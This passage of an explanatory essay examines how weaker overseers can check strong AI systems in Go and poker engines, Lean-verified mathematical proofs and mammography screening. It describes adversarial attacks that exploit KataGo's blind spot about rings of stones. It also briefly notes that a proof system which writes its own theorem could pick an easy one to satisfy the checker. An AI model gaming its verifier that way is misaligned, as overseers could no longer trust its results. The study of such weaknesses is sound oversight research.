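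If the proof covers a position, the program's move is correct and a human override can't improve it. People don't have to rely on the program's record against human players, because Schaeffer made the proof available for others to verify. An engine that beats people but has no such proof offers no guarantee that its moves are correct, because its evaluations are estimates and some may be badly wrong.

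Engines for chess and Go are strong in this weaker sense. In Go, programs can prove the answers to some local problems, such as whether one group of stones can survive, but they are far from being able to do this for a whole game. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines 83 local problems that solvers have solved by proof.

### How AlphaGo learned

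In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A Go player has about 250 legal moves on a turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016).

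Search with a scoring function had worked for chess, checkers and Othello, but experts doubted that anyone could write a good enough scoring function for Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, divides Go programs into three generations. The first used handwritten rules and played like average amateurs. The second sampled many possible continuations of the game and reached strong amateur level. The third combined this sampling with neural networks and surpassed all human players.

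DeepMind first trained a network for AlphaGo to predict experts' moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server, which it did correctly 57 percent of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from its wins more likely and those from its losses less likely. After this, it won more than 80 percent of its games against the version trained only on human moves.

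DeepMind also trained a second network to estimate who would win from a given position. When trained on positions from complete human games, it memorized the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone. The team therefore generated 30 million new positions, each from a separate self-play game. During play, AlphaGo used the first network to choose which moves to examine and the second to help score the resulting positions. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat Fan Hui 5–0.

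In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played the now-famous Move 37, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes as defying centuries of conventional wisdom. A strong player who had to approve AlphaGo's moves might well have rejected it.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, the next version, used no human games at all. In Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the training loop runs as follows:

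1. A network starts with random settings. For any position it outputs a probability for each legal move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v.
2. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network, and these produce a better set of move probabilities, π.
3. When the game ends, the program applies the scoring rules. The result, z, is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
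4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

The training reduces this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong winner. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search rated highly. The last term penalizes large values of the network's settings, θ, which makes the network less likely to memorize individual games.

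Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network then learns to predict those moves. A better network in turn makes the next search better. Even after training, the final network played much better with search, with an Elo rating of 5,185 compared with 3,055 without it.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against the version that had beaten professionals 60–0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero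 extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

Each step of the loop depends on a feature that few tasks outside games have. The program can simulate a move only because exact rules determine what happens next. It can label every game without asking anyone because the rules also determine the winner. If people disputed the score, or the program could measure it only roughly, the network would learn any errors in the score.

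The number of trials is just as important. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game takes 200 moves, the 4.9 million training games would have taken more than twelve years to play one at a time. DeepMind finished them in three days by running many at once.

### Hidden cards and extra players

Chess and Go players see the whole board and face one opponent. Poker players can't see each other's cards, and there may be six of them at the table.

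When information is hidden, the value of a move depends on what the opponent infers from it. Suppose the pot holds $1 and a player bets another $1, with either the winning hand or nothing. If one bet in three is a bluff, an opponent who calls for $1 wins $2 a third of the time and loses $1 the rest of the time, so on average calling does no better than folding. A player who never bluffed would earn less from good hands, because a sensible opponent would fold.

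A good poker program bluffs at random, at carefully chosen frequencies. Nobody can tell from one hand whether a bet on worthless cards was a mistake, and a reviewer who vetoed every such bet would ruin the strategy. Reviewing individual bets is therefore a poor way to oversee the program. People have to judge it over thousands of hands, because luck decides so many individual hands.

Libratus, which beat top professionals in two-player poker in 2017, used counterfactual regret minimization. The program plays against itself and records how much better each alternative action would have done, a quantity called regret. It then chooses actions with higher regret more often. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of its strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run.

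In games with three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, because the combined choices of the others can still beat it. Even without that guarantee, the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019.

A bigger difficulty arises when success requires cooperation. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. In theory the second player should accept any positive offer, but people often refuse unfair ones. A program that had only played itself could master the rules and still do badly with people.

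### The attack on KataGo

By 2022, the strongest Go engine available to the public was KataGo, which also learns by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat it. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't inspect the network's internal settings. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time it was winning often enough.

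The first adversary won on something close to a technicality. It left stones in territory that KataGo seemed to control, then got KataGo to pass and end the game too early. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, those stones cost KataGo the territory. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games, but only against KataGo playing with little or no search. When the team barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

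Training a new adversary against this patched version exposed a much more serious weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo does not detect the threat until it is too late. This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. When KataGo used 10 million steps, which can take more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

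Apart from its wins against KataGo, the adversary is a terrible Go player. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, which rules out the explanation that it was simply a better engine. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Elo ratings cannot describe this circle because they put every player on a single scale.

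People could also carry out the attack themselves. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used the attack against several more leading engines.

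### What a weaker observer could see

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of a game it went on to lose, and often dropped only one move before the capture. A system that alerted people when this estimate fell would have alerted them too late. A person watching the board could have noticed that the ring of stones was running out of empty points, because people easily learn to avoid this mistake.

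To be useful, that person would also have to avoid overruling moves like Move 37. Both kinds of move can look wrong, but an error is easier to check in the cyclic case, because an observer can count the empty points around the ring and see that it will soon be captured. The value of Move 37 depended on the rest of the game. A weaker player is probably a better judge of an engine's immediate tactical blunders than of its strategy.

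Under the override rule from the first section, a person who intervened only to save such rings would help, because KataGo is usually wrong in those positions. The size of the benefit would depend on the opponent. The person would almost never need to intervene against ordinary opponents, so the gain would be close to zero, but they could rescue most games against someone who knew the attack.

An engine that beats ordinary opponents may still be unreliable in some positions, because its strength is measured on the positions that usually arise and an adversary can choose others. But people deserve only limited credit for seeing the error. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them exploited the weakness before a program found it.

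### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version using only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved engine, and the adversary was soon winning often again with a slightly different ring of stones.

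Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses against newly trained adversaries. The first was KataGo's own training on attack positions, which had continued and expanded. The second was a nine-round arms race, in which the team alternately trained an engine to resist the latest adversary and an adversary to beat the latest engine. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

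| Engine under attack | Search steps per move | Share of games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any defense | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with still more | 65,536 | 56% |
| Engine from the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Engine with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

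Each adversary had trained against the engine in its row or a closely related one. The amounts of search and training vary, so the table doesn't show which defense is strongest, but every defense was beaten. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. One instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevented it from recapturing. This adversary won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 engine at 512 search steps, though it did less well against deeper search.

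*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes transformer layers with the conventional kind. In games started from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original adversary beat a conventional network 70.4 percent of the time and the mixed one 23.9 percent. The networks were small and trained on human games, and the team didn't train a new adversary against them. Retraining the adversary broke the earlier defenses, so the improvement may not last.

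### How rare such errors are, and whether training can remove them

An engine that goes wrong only when someone sets a trap may still be reliable for a student analyzing last night's game, because players don't normally build giant rings. KataGo's users didn't notice the weakness for years, which supports this. It is a good argument wherever nobody gains by fooling the machine, as is usually true of a program that reads medical scans. It is much weaker for fraud detection or computer security, where opponents try to find the machine's weaknesses.

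Engines also make mistakes when no one is trying to exploit them. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and novices learn early to work out whether the group can escape. AlphaGo Zero learned this much later in its training than many harder ideas, and ELF OpenGo, another superhuman engine, often handled ladders badly. A much weaker person may therefore be right about some common positions as well as unusual traps.

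Better training might still remove these errors. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and they suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make an engine secure. In their arms race, they used 18 times as much computing power to find attacks as to defend against them, so faster ways of finding attacks would help. The defenses had already made some attacks harder. One new adversary won 81 percent of games against the nine-round engine at 512 search steps but 4 percent at 4,096.

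Self-play may be part of the problem, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet the strategies that would expose its mistakes. It can also learn to beat its latest version while losing the ability to beat older ones. One alternative is to train against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did.

Recent results from other games are mixed. *GARIP* (2026) changed the self-play method and measured how often a newly trained opponent could beat the finished program. The change helped in games where ordinary self-play cycles through the same strategies, but in another game, programs trained by ordinary self-play were the hardest to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training against varied opponents made programs more robust in the fighting game Street Fighter, but a program trained to exploit them eventually beat every one more than half the time.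 People also beat them fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks.

Ordinary matches can miss differences in how exploitable programs are. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that programs that performed similarly against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. Each defense had only one training run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

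A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo has one or two bugs that more training could fix, or an endless supply of them. The evidence so far is mixed. Most of the attacks exploit the same error in how KataGo evaluates rings of stones, which suggests a small number of faults. But KataGo trained on examples of that error for well over a year, and new adversaries could still find versions it got wrong.

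## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A small, simple program can check every step of a mathematical proof, even if a far more capable system wrote it. By contrast, nobody can fully check a Go engine's judgment of a whole game, which is partly why KataGo's mistake about rings went unnoticed for years. Even when a proof passes, someone still has to confirm that the theorem addresses the question people meant to ask, and judge whether the answer matters.

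### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Most recent AI results use one called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013. A user might define even numbers in Lean, then claim that two even numbers always add up to an even number:

```
def IsEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

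theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b)
```

The first line defines n as even if n = k + k for some k. The theorem is that if a and b are even, then a + b is even too. To prove it, the user takes r and s such that a = r + r and b = s + s, and gives r + s as the number that, when doubled, equals a + b. Lean then confirms that (r + r) + (s + s) equals (r + s) + (r + s), using laws of arithmetic it has already checked.

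People rarely write out every step of a proof. They use helper programs that search for missing steps, or they have an AI write the whole proof. Errors by the helper or the AI shouldn't let a false theorem through, because Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, rechecks the complete proof and rejects any step that breaks a rule. Readers therefore have to trust the kernel, but they don't have to trust the author or understand the argument. The kernel is small enough for experts to examine, and other checkers can test the same proofs. Lean's timeline lists the launch of a public benchmark for independent checkers in 2026.

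Users can still leave gaps in a Lean proof by using the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, or by adding an assumption as an axiom. Lean reports both, so a reader can check for them without reading the proof. OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry".

Proofs written in ordinary prose can't be checked by computer in the same way. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents attempts at ten research problems, OpenAI said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

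The kernel could never have found any of these proofs, but checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a weak checker can oversee a much stronger system that finds proofs. A person who overrode the kernel by rejecting a step it had accepted would almost always be wrong. The kernel also lets AI developers check each attempt reliably without asking anyone, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero.

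### A true theorem that states the wrong thing

Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that the primes never end, meaning that for every number n there is a prime larger than n, but writes this in Lean:

```
theorem endless_primes : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p
```

The formal statement says that for every n there is a p such that, if p is larger than n, then p is prime. Choosing p = 0 proves this, because zero is never larger than n, and an "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The same proof would work if there were only five primes. To state that there are infinitely many, the mathematician needed "and" (∧) in place of "if … then" (→). The kernel would be right to accept the proof, because it proves the theorem as written.

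Mismatches between a formal statement and the intended theorem can be hard to see. For whole numbers from zero upward, Lean defines both 3 − 5 and division by zero as 0, so a familiar-looking formula can give unexpected results in such cases. Advanced problems depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any of them changes the theorem. Programmers have a similar problem when software tests pass faulty code.

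### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In late November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had proved problem 124 in Lean without human help. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a post on a forum for Lean users, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that before anyone got excited, someone who knew the problem should confirm that it was stated correctly in Lean and that no one had already published a solution.

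The problem is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of entries from certain lists of powers, with each entry used at most once. Each list contains the powers of a different base, so the list for 3 is 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. The bases must all be at least 3, and the sum of 1/(d − 1) over every base d must be at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet these conditions because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

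Erdős posed this problem in two versions. In a 1996 paper with three co-authors, he left out the smallest powers, including 1. In two problem collections from 1997, he allowed 1, which is a power of every base. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that the missing condition made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion, a known result.

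The short argument starts by putting all the powers in one list in increasing order. By Brown's criterion, if the list starts with 1 and no entry is larger than 1 plus the sum of everything before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. For any entry a and each base d, the powers of d that come before a add up to at least (a − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these over all the bases gives at least a − 1, so the criterion holds. The criterion fails if the list starts at 3 or higher, so the harder version needs another idea.

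Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem Erdős really asked, but he judged it about as hard as a mathematics competition problem. As far as he could tell, the proof had no bearing on the harder version.

The easier version was already in what Erdős wrote in 1997, so the translation into Lean did not introduce it. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version and written it down wrongly. He also noted some weak evidence against this, because the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution and its authors may have missed it. Comparing the Lean code with the English text could not settle which version Erdős meant.

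### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down under them. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had found such a breakdown, and linked to a written proof and a Lean version. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying it took 17 more.

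Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof to be technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) then compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found that they don't match.

A schoolbook example shows how a computer can verify a theorem without verifying the user's proof of it. A user claimed, correctly, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The user's proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the factored form equals −1. When the user asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. This established the theorem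 but left the error in the user's own proof.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that Lean has not certified the paper, not that the paper is wrong. A mathematician who uses the paper's lemma is therefore relying on a statement that Lean's kernel never checked.

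Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI said its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the result seems secure, but experts still have to review the written proof in the usual way.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

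The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean is very good at catching such mistakes in a formal proof. Mint adds that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. At least the problems with statements and hypotheses concern what was being proved as well as the steps of the proof.

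The three withdrawals out of 722 papers count only the errors that people found and OpenAI accepted, so the true number of flawed papers is probably higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Sutherland wants the company to release the failures as well.

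Since then, there have been larger claims based on proofs that people understand even less. On October 26, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework for particle physics, is mathematically sound, which is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean formalization matched the problem. They declared themselves satisfied on November 10, though they said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released. The problem's other half, about particle masses, is still open.

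On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had a Lean proof but conceded that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside his team had yet reported confirming that the Lean statement matches the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. The two articles may be describing different checks, because running the code through Lean doesn't confirm that its theorem states the intended hypothesis. The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force on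 the fluid. No outsider had checked it, and the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof needs.

### Errors in the questions

Even a question with a single numerical answer can be faulty. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that the research group Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review. On June 12, Epoch AI released a new version that, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

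According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The changes affected both the questions and the scoring procedures.

If the official answer is wrong, a model loses a point for solving the problem correctly and gains one for making the same mistake as the author. The override rule can't help, because it works only if someone knows which answers are right. Experts had already vetted the problems, so the 42 percent also suggests that human checkers miss many errors.

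### Whether machines could check the statement

AI systems are already useful for finding mismatches. In the Navier–Stokes comparison, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, described two discrepancies in about three minutes each. Bastounis and colleagues had told it where to look and that they suspected a mistranslation, so this didn't test whether it could find the discrepancies unaided. They also checked its findings by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming work.

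A surprisingly easy proof can reveal a misstated problem. Tao said nobody had noticed the flaw in problem 124 until Aristotle solved it. On the same forum, Joseph Myers, a Lean contributor, suggested running an AI on an entire public collection of formal conjectures and reporting every one that turned out to be misstated. Mathematicians could also have two systems translate a problem separately, then look for a Lean proof that the versions are equivalent. This would catch careless errors but not a misunderstanding that both systems share.

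But a system whose only goal is a proof that Lean accepts gains nothing by keeping the original argument. If it also writes the theorem, it can meet that goal more easily by choosing one that is easy to prove. Bastounis and colleagues add a theoretical objection, that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in general. That rules out a translator that never fails, but people don't have a perfect method either, and the objection is much weaker evidence about how often a good translator would fail on ordinary papers.

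The stronger objection is that the meaning may not be in the text at all, as with problem 124. Machines will probably take over most of the search for mismatches. Someone who knows what the question was for should still do the final confirmation, which is a much smaller job than reading the proof. The five physicists could do it for a proof they didn't fully understand.

### Whether machines could judge what matters

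In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom, whose website lists the problems, objected that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. An expert had to correct the claim, but GPT-5 was better than he was at searching the literature, which is a large part of judging whether a result is new.

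Another reason to give machines a role is that few people have time to read 722 manuscripts. AI may already be choosing some of the questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected the model itself had posed some of the problems in the October release. They doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of these problems, because they were so specialized or ran against expert opinion. OpenAI did not respond when asked whether the model had posed them.

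Importance, however, is a weakly specified objective. A later section covers the theory of such goals. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom built a test from open problems, 68 of which Bloom picked from a list of 652 for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3 percent of the 68, about two problems, on a budget of $300 per problem. An AI could perhaps learn to imitate Bloom's choices from past examples. Timothy Chow set a harder goal on the Lean forum, a machine that could propose conjectures whose solutions give mathematicians tools for other problems. He thought this would be difficult but maybe not impossible.

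Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and a proof that nobody can follow doesn't give them that. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how people dealt with an earlier Lean proof from Aristotle. One person ran the system again to simplify the proof, another searched the literature, Tao pointed out that the result could be stronger, and the author wrote it up for human readers. AI systems may soon do much of this work, including the explanation. But an explanation succeeds only if mathematicians can use it, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper would need "some serious re-writing" before they could.

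## Reading mammograms

A radiologist who reports a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) as normal may wait two years to find out whether that was right, whereas Lean can accept or reject a finished proof at once. Screening has a fairly clear goal, to find cancers early and leave healthy women alone. But the answers come late or not at all, so it is hard to tell whether a program reads mammograms better than a person, or whether having a person check the program helps.

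### How breast screening works

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Germany. Two radiologists independently read four images of each woman. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the program recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan. Some women then have a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for examination.

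Of every 1,000 women in the German data, about 118 had a consensus conference, 42 went back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 turned out to have cancer. With so few cancers, overall accuracy is a poor measure of screening, so researchers report sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, and specificity, the share of healthy women it clears.

Interval cancers, which are found between a normal screening result and the next appointment, make up around 30 percent of cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grew quickly after the screening, some did not show on the image, and radiologists missed others. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists review the earlier mammograms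 of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, the radiologists saw nothing abnormal in 82 of the cases (69 percent), so better human reading could have caught at most the other 37.

An AI model might find signs that people can't see. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a model gave its highest suspicion score to about 45 percent of the mammograms that preceded interval cancers. Nobody could have known at the time which of its warnings were right, because doctors biopsy only women whom radiologists have recalled. If radiologists dismiss an image that a model flags, the warning looks like a false alarm unless a cancer appears later. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

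Finding more cancers is also an imperfect goal, because some would never have caused harm, especially among those confined to the milk ducts (called in situ). Finding one of these counts as a success in the statistics, but the woman may go through treatment she didn't need.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's public screening program. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

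In the AI group, a program scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the figures for cancers found and workload, and the rest of the table comes from Gommers and colleagues.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
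|---|---|---|
| Radiologists per examination | One, or two for the highest score | Two |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

False alarms were equally common in both groups, at about 1.5 percent of healthy women. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and its designers had decided in advance to accept AI support if that rate was at most 20 percent higher than with standard reading. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so AI support narrowly passed. The cancer news site ecancer reported that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12 percent, but the trial did not establish this, because a difference of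 that size could easily be due to chance.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer but needs interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but lowered interval cancers by only about 0.2, so most of the extra cancers must be ones that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. This is plausible, and later screening rounds can test it. If the program mainly finds cancers sooner, radiologists should find fewer in the same women next time.

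MASAI shows that a program can take over most of the second radiologist's work. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the study doesn't show what would happen without the first radiologist. The same is true of ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers in that study than two radiologists did, and recalled 4 percent fewer women.

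### The German study

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, was much larger but kept both radiologists. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The program, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged 57 percent of examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the program rated it highly suspicious, a feature called the safety net displayed a warning and marked the area, and the radiologist could reconsider.

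After statistical adjustment, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women with AI support, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. In the raw data, however, the gap in cancers found was smaller, 6.4 to 6.0, and they recalled more women with AI support, 44.5 compared with 38.4.

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the AI software to read the examinations tagged "normal" and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the new software lacked a zoom function they wanted. The group without AI therefore received a disproportionate share of suspicious images.

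Eisemann and colleagues learned of this while they were still collecting data, and replaced their planned analysis with one that corrects for which radiologists read an examination and whether the program tagged it as normal. Their checks on simulated data, and a test in which the correct answer was no effect, suggest that the correction works. But it can only remove differences the team recorded. If radiologists also switched software because an image looked difficult, some bias would remain. MASAI avoids this problem through random assignment, so it provides better evidence despite its smaller sample.

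PRAIM's safety-net result depends less on the adjustment. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0, although the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and Eisemann and colleagues say it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn whether they were right.

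The study also shows what radiologists add by reading examinations that the program tagged "normal". In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women with such examinations, and 20 of them had cancer. These overrides fail the majority test from the first section by a wide margin. They are worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 94 times as bad as a needless recall, before counting the radiologists' time. At the average of 39 seconds per examination, reading the 154,891 tagged examinations once takes about 1,700 hours, or more than 80 hours for each cancer found.

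Careful readers might have found more than twenty cancers. In the group without AI support, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the program had tagged as normal, almost twice the rate in the group with AI support. The numbers are small and the groups weren't randomly assigned, so the difference may mean nothing. It could also mean that radiologists look less carefully at an image once they have seen it tagged as normal.

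### Why a better prediction did not help radiologists

Radiologists who see an AI's prediction don't necessarily make better decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this with chest X-rays. They gave 227 professional radiologists past cases from Stanford's hospitals. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI prediction added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The AI had learned from about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories.

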